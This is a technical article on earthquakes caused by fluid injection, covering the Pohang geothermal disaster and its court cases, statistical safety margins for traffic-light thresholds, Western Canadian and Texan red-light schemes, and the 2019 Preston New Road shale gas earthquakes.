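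Prosecutors counted fewer victims than the white paper, probably because a criminal charge needs proof of harm to each person. They investigated 184 possible victims and confirmed 81, one of whom died, and their count also covers a magnitude 4.6 earthquake in February 2018. Westaway estimates the economic consequences at about $300 million, nearly four times the white paper's 85 billion won (about $80 million at the time), so his figure presumably includes more than direct damage to property.

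### A traffic light without a regulator

South Korea had no rules for earthquakes caused by industry, so, as Westaway explains, the developer and its research partners could choose their own traffic-light thresholds. *First field application of cyclic soft stimulation* (Hofmann, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2019) describes a site-specific system for the August stimulation. The target was to keep every earthquake below magnitude 2.0.

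On 13 August the project measured the stimulation's largest earthquake at magnitude 1.93, close to the limit, and injection ended the next day. The commission that the government appointed after the disaster put the same earthquake far below the limit, with a moment magnitude of about 1.2 and a local magnitude of 0.67. Westaway concluded that the project's values were more accurate.

The equipment behind the traffic light had other problems. Westaway found that the team had not set up its processing software correctly until August 2017. Before then, the team could not calculate moment magnitudes and had to develop a substitute scale, which was accurate but took a lot of extra work. Some seismographs had stopped working for lack of maintenance. The team had moved others to quieter sites without renaming them, which made it easy to match a recording to the wrong site.

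The project reported to the government ministries and agencies that oversaw it. Westaway found no record that the developer had told any authority, or the press, that its work was causing the earthquakes. The operator at Basel had to show that restarting was safe, but no law required the Pohang developer to do so after April 2017.

It is also unclear which earthquakes such thresholds are meant to prevent. Stanford News' *Lessons from Pohang* reports a Stanford geophysicist's observation that authorities and drillers tend to concentrate on preventing small earthquakes that people can feel, and pay less attention to the much less likely one that does serious harm. Operators can limit the small earthquakes and still learn little about the chance of a large one.

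### The unmapped fault and the limit on volume

The government commission reported in March 2019 that the stimulations had triggered the earthquake. Its main evidence was the location and timing of the small earthquakes, which traced the activity to a fault that nobody had mapped before the project. "Triggered" here means that the injections started the slip but natural stress supplied most of the energy.

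That distinction undermines a safeguard that many projects had relied on. According to Stanford News, a common hypothesis was that an operator could avoid large earthquakes by keeping the injected volume below a certain amount. In the best-known version, which the seismologist Arthur McGarr published in 2014, the largest possible seismic moment is

M₀(max) = G ΔV

where G is the stiffness of the rock, about 3 × 10¹⁰ pascals, and ΔV is the volume of water injected. The reasoning is that the added water strains the surrounding rock, and that earthquakes release only the strain the water has added.

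The five Pohang stimulations injected a total of 12,798 cubic metres of water. For that volume, the formula gives a maximum moment of 3.8 × 10¹⁴ newton-metres, or a magnitude of about 3.7. More than half of the water had flowed back out by November 2017, and the 5,841 cubic metres still underground give a maximum magnitude of about 3.5. The actual earthquake had a moment of about 2 × 10¹⁷ newton-metres, over 500 times the higher of the two limits. Under the formula, a magnitude 5.5 earthquake would have required injecting almost seven million cubic metres. The Basel project injected nearly as much water as the Pohang project, and its largest earthquake released less than a thousandth of the energy of the Pohang earthquake.

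The limit failed because it accounts only for the strain that the water adds. A fault close to slipping already holds strain, and once slip begins, it can spread to parts of the fault that the water never reached. The size of the earthquake then depends on how much of the fault is ready to move, which can't be determined from the volume of water.

Computer models of the site suggest how small a push was enough. Seismologists combine the terms of the slip condition into one quantity, the Coulomb failure stress:

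CFS = τ − μ(σ − p)

A rise in CFS brings the fault closer to slipping. In the modelling that Min and colleagues summarise, CFS had risen by 0.145 MPa where the earthquake began, about one six-hundredth of the peak pressure at the wellhead. Water pressure accounted for a fifth of this rise. The rest came from fractures opening and slipping near the wells, and this stress reached the fault immediately, well before the water did. Westaway and others have proposed that surface water also contributed by dissolving minerals in the fault and weakening it. Scientists have not settled how much each process mattered.

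Injecting more fluid generally increases stress and causes more earthquakes, but staying under a volume limit did not prevent a large earthquake on this fault.

### Could the small earthquakes have predicted the large one?

In 2020 Langenbruch and colleagues, who included members of the government commission, applied the Gutenberg-Richter relation to the small earthquakes at Pohang to estimate how likely a large one had been. They found a b-value of 0.61 for the earthquakes linked to PX-2, whereas natural earthquakes usually have a value of about 1. At b = 0.61, about one in 560 earthquakes of magnitude 1 or more should reach 5.5, compared with about one in 89,000 at b = 1.1.

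Westaway sets out their results before disputing them. They put the chance of a magnitude 5.5 earthquake at about 2.3% by the time of the disaster. They put the loss that the project had a 1% chance of causing at $10 million after the first stimulation, about $1 billion after April 2017 and $3.2 billion after September 2017. They called the risk in November 2017 unacceptable. On their analysis, the developer could have seen a significant risk as early as February 2016, before any earthquake had reached magnitude 2.

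Westaway attributes the low b-value to faulty measurement. The permanent stations sampled ground motion only 100 times a second, which is too slow to capture the rapid vibrations of very small earthquakes. South Korea's formula for local magnitude was unreliable at short distances. The analysts also assumed that a tenfold difference in signal height meant one unit of magnitude, but the August 2017 recordings suggested the ratio was closer to twenty. He argues that, overall, these errors made the smallest earthquakes look smaller than they were, which stretched the range of magnitudes and lowered the b-value.

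With his corrections, b rises to about 1.1 and the 1% loss falls from $3.2 billion to about $0.5 million, which insurance could easily cover. His figures imply a roughly 0.2% chance of an earthquake of magnitude 5.5 or more. He concluded that the small earthquakes gave the developer no reason to suspend the project and that the criticism on this point was unfair.

Langenbruch and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply. Westaway was not a neutral party, because he co-authored the report on the August stimulation and the research programme behind that stimulation also funded his paper. But his corrections are specific enough for others to check, and he is right that an estimate this dependent on b needs accurate magnitudes for the smallest earthquakes, which are the hardest to measure.

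But Westaway's argument does not clear the project as a whole. Counting earthquakes by size leaves out where they happened, and their locations were a main part of the commission's evidence. Westaway also writes that the chance of a large earthquake is not simply a matter of extrapolation, and he criticises the project for missing the 2015 burst. The disaster is weak evidence against his lower estimate, since an earthquake of that size was about ten times more likely by Langenbruch's figures. The evidence is weak because researchers chose to study Pohang because the earthquake happened.

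### The criminal and civil cases

In August 2024 prosecutors charged five people with professional negligence causing death and injury, according to Asia Business Daily's *Prosecutors Indict 5 People Related to ‘Pohang Earthquake Trigger’*. Two were from the company that led the project, two from a government-funded research institute and one from a university foundation.

The prosecutors alleged that the project's leaders had privately concluded that the April 2017 earthquake was induced, but reported it to ministries and agencies as an unavoidable natural event. They also alleged that the leaders had injected 1,722 tons of water in the last stimulation, when the plan was for 320. That is about 1,722 cubic metres, less than the 2,335 that Min and colleagues give, but both figures are more than five times the alleged plan. The prosecutors also accused the team of neglecting its seismometers,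 not analysing induced earthquakes in real time, and designing an inadequate traffic light and then failing to follow it. A prosecution official blamed "reckless continuation of the project solely to achieve successful evaluation".

Prosecutors did not charge the officials who supervised the project. The officials had apparently believed the report that the April earthquake was natural, so it was hard to show they could have foreseen a larger one.

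In July 2026 the Pohang branch of the Daegu District Court acquitted all five defendants (남, 2026, *포항시 "'촉발지진' 형사재판 판결 별개로 시민 피해 회복에 최선*). The prosecutors appealed within days. They said the court had accepted that the stimulations caused the earthquake but had not found that the defendants breached their duty of care (이, 2026, *‘포항촉발지진 관계자 5명 무죄' 불복한 검찰, "사실오인·법리오해" 항소 [사건수첩]*). 서울신문's *포항지진 전원 무죄에 검찰 항소…지역사회 우려도 지속* (2026) described protests in Pohang and concern that the acquittals would affect the civil suits.

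In the civil case, a district court awarded residents two to three million won each in November 2023, but the Daegu High Court overturned the award in May 2025. The case was still before the Supreme Court in October 2026, when Pohang's mayor consulted a former justice of that court about how to win it, according to 최 (2026), in *포항시, 촉발지진 대법원 상고심 총력전…인과관계·국가 책임 규명에 사활*.

박 (2026), in *[단독] '포항지진' 관리·감독한 에기평·지질연도 배상책임…법원 “안전의무 당연*, reported in August that, in a separate ruling, a court had held the project's supervisors, the state energy technology agency (KETEP) and the national geoscience institute (KIGAM), jointly liable and set their share of responsibility at 30%. The court also ordered a company, Innogeo, to pay 2.3 billion won, but Innogeo has practically ceased business and may never pay. KETEP, KIGAM and the opposing party, the fire insurance association, have all appealed.

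### A wrong threshold, or a warning nobody acted on?

A moderately lower red-light threshold would have made no difference to the September 2017 stimulation, because its largest earthquake was magnitude 1.7, below the 2.0 that the team had aimed for in August. A limit as low as Britain's 0.5 would have stopped the injection, but it would also have stopped every earlier stimulation, starting in early 2016. It might have prevented the disaster by ending the project almost as soon as it began.

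The April 2017 earthquake was the better opportunity to intervene. It exceeded magnitude 2.0 by more than a full unit, so it was large enough to trigger a red light set at that level, seven months before the disaster. It mattered whether the red light ended the project or only the stimulation under way. If it ended only the stimulation, safety depended on a resumption criterion, a condition that the operator must meet before restarting. An outside authority could have required the developer to explain the April earthquake and map the fault behind it before injecting again, but no Korean law required this.

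The evidence therefore points more to an institutional failure than to a badly chosen threshold. Individuals' share of the blame is much less certain. If the prosecutors' main allegation is true, the instruments detected the earthquake but the developer reported a false cause for it, so officials knew that an earthquake had happened but not that the project was responsible. The acquittals do not settle whether the system was adequate, because the court had to decide whether five people were criminally negligent.

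The operator's account of the cause should not have carried so much weight in any case. A company that is allowed to continue after a natural earthquake, but not after an induced one, has a reason to call an earthquake natural. The company at Strasbourg also denied causing the November 2019 earthquake, but an expert committee later disagreed. A safer rule would treat every earthquake near the well as induced until someone independent of the operator shows otherwise.

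Acting on the April warning might not have prevented the magnitude 5.5 earthquake. The developer had already injected 8,708 cubic metres by then, about two-thirds of the eventual total, and the fault was close enough to slipping in 2015 for leaking drilling mud to set off earthquakes on it. In the models that Min and colleagues describe, stress on the fault rises as soon as an injection begins, so cancelling the August and September stimulations would probably have lowered the chance of the magnitude 5.5 earthquake, though nobody can say by how much.

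## How far below the harm a red light must be set

At Basel the largest earthquake after the stop was 0.8 magnitude units larger than the largest one before it, and at Pohang it was more than two units larger. But researchers studied those projects because they went badly, so the two cases can't show how wide a safety margin operators usually need. To estimate that, seismologists have collected larger sets of earthquake sequences and measured how far magnitudes jump during injection and how far they rise after it.

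### Jumps and late increases in 35 sequences

*Green, yellow, red, or out of the blue?* (Verdon and Bommer, 2021) compiled 35 sequences of earthquakes linked to hydraulic fracturing for shale gas in Canada, the United States, China and Britain. For each sequence, it reported the largest jump in magnitude from one record-setting earthquake to the next.

| Largest jump in the sequence | Sequences | Share |
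|---|---|---|
| Under 1 unit | 21 | 60% |
| 1 to 2 units | 8 | 23% |
| Over 2 units | 4 | 11% |
| No smaller earthquake recorded first | 2 | 6% |

The largest confirmed jump was 2.7 units, in the Montney shale of British Columbia in August 2015.

In 26 of the 35 sequences, the largest earthquake came while the operator was still injecting. In the other nine (26%), magnitudes rose after injection ended, by at most 1.6 units. Six of the nine increases came within four days, and the longest delay was 23 days, much shorter than the 25 weeks at Strasbourg or the two months at Pohang. Fracturing a shale well usually takes days or weeks and disturbs rock within a kilometre or two, so Verdon and Bommer had expected the earthquakes to follow it closely. The 23-day maximum is therefore a poor guide to how long a geothermal operator should keep monitoring.

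No sequence combined a very large jump in magnitude during injection with another large increase afterwards, so Verdon and Bommer based the safety margin on the larger of the two rather than their sum. They report that neither exceeded two magnitude units in 85% of the sequences, although their table gives 29 of 35, or 83%. They conclude that regulators may need to set the red light as much as two units below the magnitude they want to avoid. In their detailed discussion, they call a gap of 2 to 2.5 units reasonable. A regulator who wants to prevent a magnitude 4 earthquake would then stop injection at about magnitude 2 or slightly lower.

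The sample is biased, as Verdon and Bommer acknowledge. Most fractured wells cause no detected earthquakes, and researchers rarely write about them. The chance that the next well will produce a jump of more than two units must therefore be much lower than 11%. This bias matters less for choosing a margin, because the margin applies only at wells whose earthquakes reach the red light, and those wells probably resemble the published cases more than the quiet ones. The sample also contains no geothermal projects, which is more worrying because the late increase at Pohang, a geothermal project, was larger than any of the nine in the sample.

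Chance alone would produce many of these jumps. In a series of n independent magnitudes, the expected number of records is about ln n + 0.58. Verdon and Eisner (2024) discuss this standard result in *An Empirically Constrained Forecasting Strategy for Induced Earthquake Magnitudes* as a way to judge when the next record is due. A sequence of 100 earthquakes should have about five records, including the first earthquake, and therefore about four jumps. If b is 1, the chance that at least one jump exceeds one magnitude unit is about 34%, and the chance that at least one exceeds two units is about 4%. Verdon and Bommer's shares are 34% and 11%. The comparison is rough because their sequences varied greatly in length, but it suggests that jumps of more than one unit need no special explanation, while jumps of more than two units were more common than chance predicts.

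Magnitudes also seem to climb as injection goes on, which helps the operator. In 17 of the 24 sequences for which Verdon and Bommer had full catalogues, the largest earthquake came in the later part. They put the probability of such a result at 4% if the largest earthquake were equally likely to come at any point in a sequence, as van der Elst and colleagues had argued in 2016. All the sequences in which the largest earthquake came early had few recorded earthquakes, so instruments may have missed smaller ones before it.

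Three of the four jumps of more than two magnitude units came from the Montney shale and China's Sichuan Basin. In both places, the horizontal squeeze on the rock is greater than the weight of the rock above, so faults near failure carry more shear stress than they would elsewhere at the same depth. Verdon and Bommer suggest that this produces larger earthquakes and larger jumps. Two regions are limited evidence, but if the explanation is right, a margin wide enough in Oklahoma could be too narrow in British Columbia.

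### Counting the earthquakes that follow the stop

Stanford seismologists Schultz, Ellsworth and Beroza (2022) adapted Båth's law to predict late increases. The law holds that the largest aftershock of a natural earthquake is on average about 1.2 magnitude units smaller than the main earthquake. Seismologists now explain this mostly by the number of earthquakes in each group. A larger group is likely to have a larger maximum, and at b = 1 a group with ten times as many earthquakes should have a maximum about one unit higher. *Statistical bounds on how induced seismicity stops* applies the same reasoning to the earthquakes before and after an operator stops injecting.

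Let N_S be the number of earthquakes during injection and N_T the number of trailing events. The stimulation share is

R_S = N_S / (N_S + N_T)

and the number of trailing events per earlier event is

r = N_T / N_S = 1/R_S − 1

In about 80 sequences, including those at Basel, Pohang and Berlín, R_S, the share of earthquakes that came before the stop, had a mean of 77% and a median of 86%. The mean is lower because in a few sequences most of the earthquakes came after the stop. A share of 86% means about 0.16 earthquakes after the stop for each one before it.

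Schultz and colleagues use the idea in two forms, which are easy to confuse because both give a difference in magnitude. One compares the largest earthquake of the whole sequence with the largest during injection:

M(whole) − M(injection) ≈ (1/b) log₁₀(1/R_S) + scatter

The other compares the largest trailing event with the largest earthquake during injection:

M(trailing) − M(injection) ≈ (1/b) log₁₀(r) + scatter

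With R_S at 86% and b at 1, the whole-sequence form is centred on +0.07 and the trailing form on −0.79, so confusing them causes an error of about 0.86 units. The scatter reflects chance variation in each group. It is as likely to be negative as positive, and at b = 1 it adds more than 0.95 units about one time in ten.

The trailing form fitted the data reasonably well. When Schultz and colleagues plotted the observed differences against (1/b) log₁₀(r), the slope was 1.06 ± 0.16, compared with a theoretical value of 1. The intercept was 0.58 ± 0.18, compared with the roughly 0.43 they expected from a correction for sample size. Both values are slightly high, perhaps because scientists prefer to publish sequences with striking late earthquakes.

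Part of the fit may be circular. A large trailing event sets off aftershocks, which also count as trailing events. Pohang has a low R_S largely because of aftershocks from the magnitude 5.5 earthquake, so that earthquake partly caused the high count of trailing events that is supposed to predict it.

### The chance of a larger earthquake after the stop

Under the same assumption that all the magnitudes in a sequence are independent draws from one Gutenberg-Richter distribution, every earthquake is equally likely to be the largest. The probability of a late increase, in which the largest earthquake is a trailing event, is therefore the trailing events' share of the total, r / (1 + r).

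To find the chance that the trailing maximum is higher by at least d units, subtract d from every trailing magnitude and discard the earthquakes that fall below the smallest size counted. By the Gutenberg-Richter relation, a fraction 10^(−bd) of the trailing events remains, and their reduced magnitudes have the same distribution as the originals. The trailing maximum beats the earlier one by d whenever one of these remaining events is still the largest of all. This amounts to replacing r with r·10^(−bd), which gives

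P = r·10^(−bd) / (1 + r·10^(−bd))

The table shows the results for b = 1.

| Trailing events per earlier event (r) | Trailing maximum larger at all | Larger by 1 unit or more | Larger by 2 units or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 17% | 2% | 0.2% |
| 3 | 75% | 23% | 3% |

Verdon and Bommer simulated the case in the first row by drawing 1,000 magnitudes and then another 200. They report probabilities of slightly below 20%, 2% and 1%. The 1% must be wrong, because at b = 1 each extra unit of magnitude should cut the probability about tenfold. The correct value is 0.2%. Their advice on the margin still holds, because it rests mainly on the jumps they observed.

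Nobody knows r when the pumps stop. In the simplest model that Schultz and colleagues give,

r = (ΔT + f·τ) / T_S

where T_S is how long injection lasted, ΔT is how long the earthquakes take to respond to the stop, τ is how slowly their rate then decays, and f is the rate just after the response divided by the rate just before. For two weeks of injection, a response after an hour, a decay time of three days and no change in the initial rate, r is about 0.2. If the decay time were six weeks, r would be about 3 and a larger earthquake after the stop would be likely. The operator can't measure τ well until after the stop, when it is too late to set the red light lower.

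An operator with no local information could average over the range of R_S seen elsewhere. Using the distribution that Schultz and colleagues fitted to their data gives probabilities of about 21% for any increase, 6% for one unit or more and 1% for two units or more. The 1% is about five times the figure for r = 0.2, because the few sequences with many trailing events account for most of the large increases. The shares in Verdon and Bommer's sample were higher, at 26% for any increase and 9% for more than one unit, as expected from a sample weighted towards troublesome wells.

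The calculation also assumes that b stays the same after the stop. At Basel it appeared to fall from 1.56 to 1.15, which would make large trailing events more likely than any formula with a constant b predicts.

### From probabilities to a margin

These probabilities compare trailing events with the largest earlier earthquake. A regulator has to choose a threshold before any earthquake has happened, and the earthquake that crosses it can land well above it, with the same odds as any magnitude jump: at b = 1, one in ten for at least one unit and one in a hundred for at least two. Trailing events add to this. As long as the result is small, the chance that some earthquake ends up at least d units above the red light, once the light has been triggered, is roughly

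P ≈ (1 + r)·10^(−bd) = 10^(−bd) / R_S

The whole-sequence form includes the 1/R_S term again, which makes it better for setting thresholds. *Red-light thresholds for induced seismicity in the UK* (Schultz, Baptie and colleagues, 2023) uses it to simulate the largest earthquake after a red light, relative to the red light.

With r = 0.2 and b = 1, the chance of ending up two units or more above the red light is about 1.2%. Trailing events contribute a sixth of that, and the triggering earthquake contributes the rest. With r = 3, the chance is about 4%, and trailing events contribute three-quarters of it. To keep the chance at 1%, the regulator would need a margin of about 2.1 units with r = 0.2 and 2.6 with r = 3. These margins are close to the 2 to 2.5 units that Verdon and Bommer reached from their observed sequences. The agreement between two fairly different methods is the best reason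 to take a margin of that size seriously.

The margin is inversely proportional to b, however, and b can be hard to measure. In the dispute over Pohang, one side put b at 0.61 and the other at about 1.1. With r = 0.2, a 1% chance would require a margin of 3.4 units if b is 0.61 and 1.9 units if b is 1.1.

### Western Canada's red light at magnitude 4

Regulators in Alberta and British Columbia have used a red light for hydraulic fracturing long enough to show how one performs. According to the Alberta Geological Survey, Alberta issued its rule for the Fox Creek area on 19 February 2015. The rule covers fracturing in the Duvernay formation and requires operators to assess the earthquake hazard and plan a response. Amber begins at local magnitude 2 and red at 4.

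Kao, Visser and colleagues (2018), in *Performance assessment of the induced seismicity traffic light protocol*, found that Alberta and British Columbia had each had three red-light earthquakes since 2014, all related to hydraulic fracturing. Operators had some warning in all three Alberta cases and one in British Columbia, because at least one earthquake between magnitude 2 and 4 came first. The other two in British Columbia had no amber-level earthquake before them. Birkelo, Ellsworth and colleagues (2018), in *Introduction to this special section*, add that some of the six came after injection had ended, when the operator had no injection left to stop. An earthquake near Crooked Lake, Alberta, in June 2015 was probably one of these. Verdon and Bommer's table lists it as seven days after injection and 1.6 magnitude units larger than any earthquake during injection.

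Kao and colleagues considered the threshold of 4 adequate, but whether it is depends on what the regulators want to prevent. Verdon and Bommer take magnitude 4 as roughly the point at which some types of building may suffer light damage. If the aim is to avoid that damage, a red light at 4 comes on when the damage may already have happened, and the recommended two-unit margin would put the red light at 2, where Alberta has its amber light. A red light at 4 does have that margin if the aim is to avoid a magnitude 6 earthquake. When Verdon and Bommer wrote, no earthquake above magnitude 5 caused by fracturing was known in the region. They caution against crediting the rule for this, because some of the earthquakes above magnitude 4 came before the rule existed, and local geology or chance could also explain why none exceeded 5.

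Alberta sets lower limits where more is at stake. The red light is magnitude 3.0 near the town of Red Deer and 2.5 near the Brazeau Dam. Even these limits would miss some jumps. In March 2019 a magnitude 4.2 earthquake near Red Deer was a jump of 2.4 units from the largest earlier earthquake in its sequence, which was only about 1.8. Neither a red light at 3.0 nor an amber light at 2 would have given any warning.

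### Working back from households in Texas

A fixed margin of two units still leaves the regulator to decide which magnitude is harmful, and the answer depends on who lives nearby. An earthquake that damages hundreds of houses in a town may damage none in open country. Schultz, Beroza and Ellsworth (2021), in *A risk-based approach for managing hydraulic fracturing–induced seismicity*, developed a way to calculate the red light from the number of households affected, and applied it to the Eagle Ford shale in southern Texas. The method works like this:

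1. Pick a possible well site and a trial red-light magnitude.
2. Simulate the largest earthquake that would result if the operator stopped there, counting both the one that triggered the red light and any that followed.
3. Estimate the shaking around the site, allowing for soft ground that amplifies it.
4. Convert the shaking into the probability that a household will feel it strongly or suffer damage, and use a population map to count the households affected.
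5. Repeat the simulation 300 times with different random inputs to obtain a range of outcomes.
6. Do the same for other magnitudes and sites.
7. Decide how many affected households are acceptable, and find the magnitude at each site that just meets the limit.

For nuisance, the limit was a 50% chance that 300,000 households would feel shaking they would call "exciting". Only about 0.2% of people report what they feel, so the authorities could expect several hundred reports, which Schultz and colleagues considered manageable. For damage, the limit was a 50% chance that 30 households would suffer at least slight damage. The researchers call these limits subjective and say communities, regulators and operators should set their own.

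Based on damage alone, the red light could be as high as magnitude 5.0 in the empty southwest, but it fell to about 3.0 around small towns such as Cotulla and Pearsall and to about 2.0 where the shale approaches the Mexican cities of Nuevo Laredo and Piedras Negras. The thresholds based on nuisance varied more smoothly, because people feel moderate earthquakes over hundreds of kilometres. They were 3.7 in the northeast and 4.1 in the southwest. The final map uses the lower of the two thresholds at each point, and its average is 3.8. Because of the nuisance limit, an operator in the southwest would have to stop well before magnitude 5.

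A single threshold for the whole region would have been too strict in some places and too lax in others. Jack Baker, an engineer who helped develop an earlier version of the method, made the same argument in Stanford News (2020). He said the method could account for places such as Oklahoma, where builders did not design for strong shaking. *A strategy for choosing red-light thresholds to manage hydraulic fracturing induced seismicity* extends the approach to other North American shales, including the Duvernay and the Montney.

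The method makes the regulator's choice of limits explicit, but the result depends heavily on that choice. When Schultz and colleagues checked their map against past earthquakes in the Eagle Ford, four would have triggered a red light, the largest a magnitude 4.8 in 2011. Earlier research had linked all four to oil and gas extraction, not to fracturing. The number of earthquakes that would have triggered a red light ranged from one under the most tolerant limits they tried to 28 under the strictest.

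A limit defined as a 50% chance also doesn't restrict how bad the worst outcomes can be. In half of the simulated cases at the threshold, more than 30 households suffer damage, with no cap on the number. A regulator worried about a rare disaster such as Pohang's would need to base the limit on a much less likely outcome, which would lower the red light.

Schultz and colleagues found that the forecast of the largest earthquake influenced the thresholds most, followed by the prediction of ground shaking. Errors in population, depth and soil made little difference. A more detailed map of houses would therefore not make up for a poor estimate of what happens after operations stop.

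### What the instruments miss

Some of the sudden jumps may reflect gaps in the records. Two of Verdon and Bommer's sequences, one in the Montney and one in Carter County, Oklahoma, had no recorded earthquake before the largest. Both areas had only regional instruments, which are usually too far from the wells to detect the smallest earthquakes. At b = 1, a network that detects nothing below magnitude 2 misses 99% of the earthquakes above magnitude 0. For another Montney sequence, Verdon and Bommer could say only that the jump was at least 1.8 magnitude units, assuming the network would have recorded any earthquake of magnitude 2 or more.

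Undetected small earthquakes can make the jump to the largest one look bigger than it was. The first catalogue of the November 2018 earthquakes near Septimus, British Columbia, contained no smaller earthquakes before the largest one. Two later teams analysed the recordings more closely and found some, which reduced the jump, but it was still 2.1 magnitude units. According to Verdon and Eisner, another team used a machine-learning program to search existing recordings from Oklahoma and lowered the detection limit by at least one magnitude unit. At b = 1, that means detecting about ten times as many earthquakes.

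Some of the largest jumps in the statistics are therefore probably too large. That is little help to an operator with a sparse network, because an early earthquake found only in a reanalysis years later gives no warning. The margin has to account for the instruments on site as well as the rock.

The magnitudes are also uncertain. Verdon and Bommer give the June 2015 Crooked Lake earthquake as 4.6 in their text and 4.0 in their table. For the August 2015 Montney earthquake, their table gives 4.1, but the title of a paper they cite gives 4.6. Different magnitude scales may explain some of this. Even specialists can easily mix up local and moment magnitude. Kao and colleagues describe Canada's red light in local magnitude, while Birkelo and colleagues, summarising their paper, give the same earthquakes in moment magnitude. If an operator's readings are half a unit too low, a two-unit margin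 shrinks to one and a half, and at b = 1 the chance of exceeding it roughly triples.

To get around this problem, the red light could be based on shaking, which is closer to the harm. Verdon and Bommer advise against relying on shaking alone, because the strongest shaking may occur between instruments and the system may depend on a single instrument that fails. They suggest using magnitude for the quick decision to stop and measured shaking for the slower decision whether to resume. Birkelo and colleagues similarly report from seismic monitoring in western Canada that more data reduce the uncertainty in magnitude, and that ground-motion measurements add information that magnitude leaves out.

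### When earlier earthquakes stop being a guide

An operator with good data can try to estimate the next record magnitude from the earthquakes so far. Verdon and Eisner tested eight versions of this approach on 331 record-setting earthquakes in 86 sequences. To reduce the bias towards troublesome sites, they matched the 35 sequences in Oklahoma, Kansas and Texas that reached magnitude 4 with 35 that never exceeded 3.5, and added 16 from elsewhere. Four versions use the past jumps between records to estimate how big the next jump could be, and add that to the current record. The other four estimate an upper limit directly from the sizes of the earthquakes so far.

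The two most cautious versions, both upper-limit estimates, never underestimated a record by more than half a unit, but they were typically off by about two units, nearly always too high. An operator who relied on them would stop many harmless projects. The versions that fitted best were typically off by 0.3 to 0.4 units but underestimated 9% to 15% of records by more than half a unit. Verdon and Eisner combine a cautious version with a close-fitting one to give a range with probabilities attached. None of the versions can predict whether or when a new record will occur.

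Like the formula for trailing events, they all assume that future earthquakes will come from the same distribution as past ones. Recent research suggests that this distribution can change partway through a project. Schultz, Lanza and colleagues (2025), in *The bound growth of induced earthquakes could de-risk hydraulic fracturing*, tested whether a physical limit was holding magnitudes down. If there is no limit, the jumps from one record magnitude to the next follow the same distribution as the magnitudes, but a limit cuts off the biggest jumps. They found a limit throughout at some sites, but only in the early stages of pumping at others. They interpret this change as the water opening new fractures at first and then reaching an existing fault.

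Experiments in three underground laboratories support this interpretation. In *Interpreting the cause of bound earthquakes at underground injection experiments*, Schultz, Villiger and colleagues (2025) found that magnitudes tended to stay limited when water fractured intact rock, but not when the fractures met relatively large existing faults. The instruments were close enough to the injection that the researchers could check the statistical result against other measurements of the rock, which is rarely possible at a commercial well.

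If something physical limits the size of the earthquakes in a sequence, a margin of two magnitude units is probably wider than necessary. The danger comes if the water reaches a fault after an operator has watched such a sequence for days or weeks. The earlier earthquakes will have been smaller than the Gutenberg-Richter relation predicts, so any margin calculated from them will be too narrow once the water reaches the fault.

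## Preston New Road: a very low red light that did not prevent the largest event

The statistics on magnitude jumps and trailing events suggest a safety margin of two to two and a half units. Britain's margin appeared wider, since its red light for hydraulic fracturing was magnitude 0.5, about three units below the size at which engineers expected plaster to crack. But in August 2019, a shale gas well at Preston New Road, near Blackpool in Lancashire, caused a magnitude 2.9 earthquake almost three days after the operator had stopped pumping.

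### How Britain arrived at 0.5

In the spring of 2011, Cuadrilla Resources fractured Britain's first shale gas well, Preese Hall, about four kilometres from Preston New Road. The largest resulting earthquake, on 1 April, had a magnitude of 2.3, and people nearby felt it. Cuadrilla suspended the work, and the government halted fracturing for more than a year while experts investigated. *High-Resolution Imaging of the ML 2.9 August 2019 Earthquake in Lancashire* (Kettlety, Verdon and colleagues, 2020) reports that the fault responsible for the Preese Hall earthquakes showed up in a survey carried out in 2012, after the injection.

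The government then introduced a traffic-light system. Amber began at magnitude 0.0, where the operator had to reduce the pressure in the well but could finish the stage, the short section of the long horizontal well being fractured. Red began at 0.5, where the operator had to stop injecting, lower the pressure, check the well for damage and wait at least 18 hours. It could resume with the regulator's approval if the earthquakes had fallen back below 0.5. For the second well at Preston New Road, the same pause applied to trailing events (earthquakes after injection had stopped) of 0.5 or more, according to DrillOrDrop's *Tremors pause fracking again at Cuadrilla's Lancashire shale gas site* (2019).

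The regulator, the Oil and Gas Authority (now the NSTA), wanted few earthquakes that people could feel and none that could damage buildings. Clarke, Verdon and colleagues (2019), in *Real-Time Imaging, Forecasting, and Management of Human-Induced Seismicity at Preston New Road*, translated these aims into magnitudes. Under a British standard for vibration from blasting and machinery, cosmetic damage starts at a ground velocity of 1.5 cm/s, which they equated with a magnitude of about 3.5. On that reading, the regulator wanted few earthquakes between magnitudes 2 and 3 and none above 3.5. Clarke and colleagues explain that the red light was set lower, at 0.5, to allow for trailing events.

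The Oil and Gas Authority's *minor seismic events recorded in Preston New Road area* describes the 18-hour pause as time for the regulator and the operator to confirm that an earthquake was in line with the operator's approved plan. This administrative check is different from testing whether the pressure underground has stopped spreading.

### The first well, 2018

Cuadrilla fractured the first well at Preston New Road between 15 October and 17 December 2018, with a five-week break. Kettlety and colleagues count six earthquakes above magnitude 0.5. Clarke and colleagues count eight: three that occurred during pumping and forced it to stop, and five trailing events. Revised magnitudes may explain the difference, since a small change can move an earthquake above or below 0.5. The largest, on 11 December, was 1.5 or 1.6 depending on the source. The British Geological Survey reported that people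 felt only two of the earthquakes.

Cuadrilla resumed after each pause, but the limit kept it from finishing much of the work. It pumped 17 of 41 planned stages, and only two received the intended 50 tons of sand, which holds the fractures open so gas can flow.

Clarke and colleagues, writing from the operator's side, presented the well as a success for forecasting. During the work, Cuadrilla had used thousands of tiny earthquakes, recorded by instruments in a neighbouring well, to forecast the largest one to expect, and had adjusted its pumping accordingly. The observed magnitudes stayed within the forecasts. In their paper, published in July 2019, a month before Cuadrilla began work on the second well, Clarke and colleagues argued that such forecasts could be more effective than simple traffic lights.

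### The second well, August 2019

The second well ran about 200 metres above the first and 200 metres to the north. Cuadrilla pumped the first five stages between 15 and 20 August without any earthquake reaching magnitude 0.5. It pumped the sixth on 21 August, and the earthquakes began to grow about four hours after pumping ended. Cuadrilla's *Preston New Road-2 HFP Report* (2020) lists every red-light event. The hours in the last column are based on timings from Kettlety and colleagues and the regulator's consultants.

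| Time | Local magnitude | Stage last pumped | Hours since that stage ended (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 Aug, 20:46 | 1.55 | 6 | 4 |
| 21 Aug, 22:42 | 0.87 | 6 | 6 |
| 22 Aug, 16:23 | 1.03 | 6 | 24 |
| 23 Aug, 23:22 | 1.05 | 7 | 9 |
| 24 Aug, 05:01 | 0.53 | 7 | 14 |
| 24 Aug, 23:01 | 2.1 | 7 | 33 |
| 26 Aug, 08:30 | 2.9 | 7 | 66 |
| 26 Aug, 22:18 | 1.0 | 7 | 80 |
| 27 Aug, 07:55 | 0.6 | 7 | 89 |

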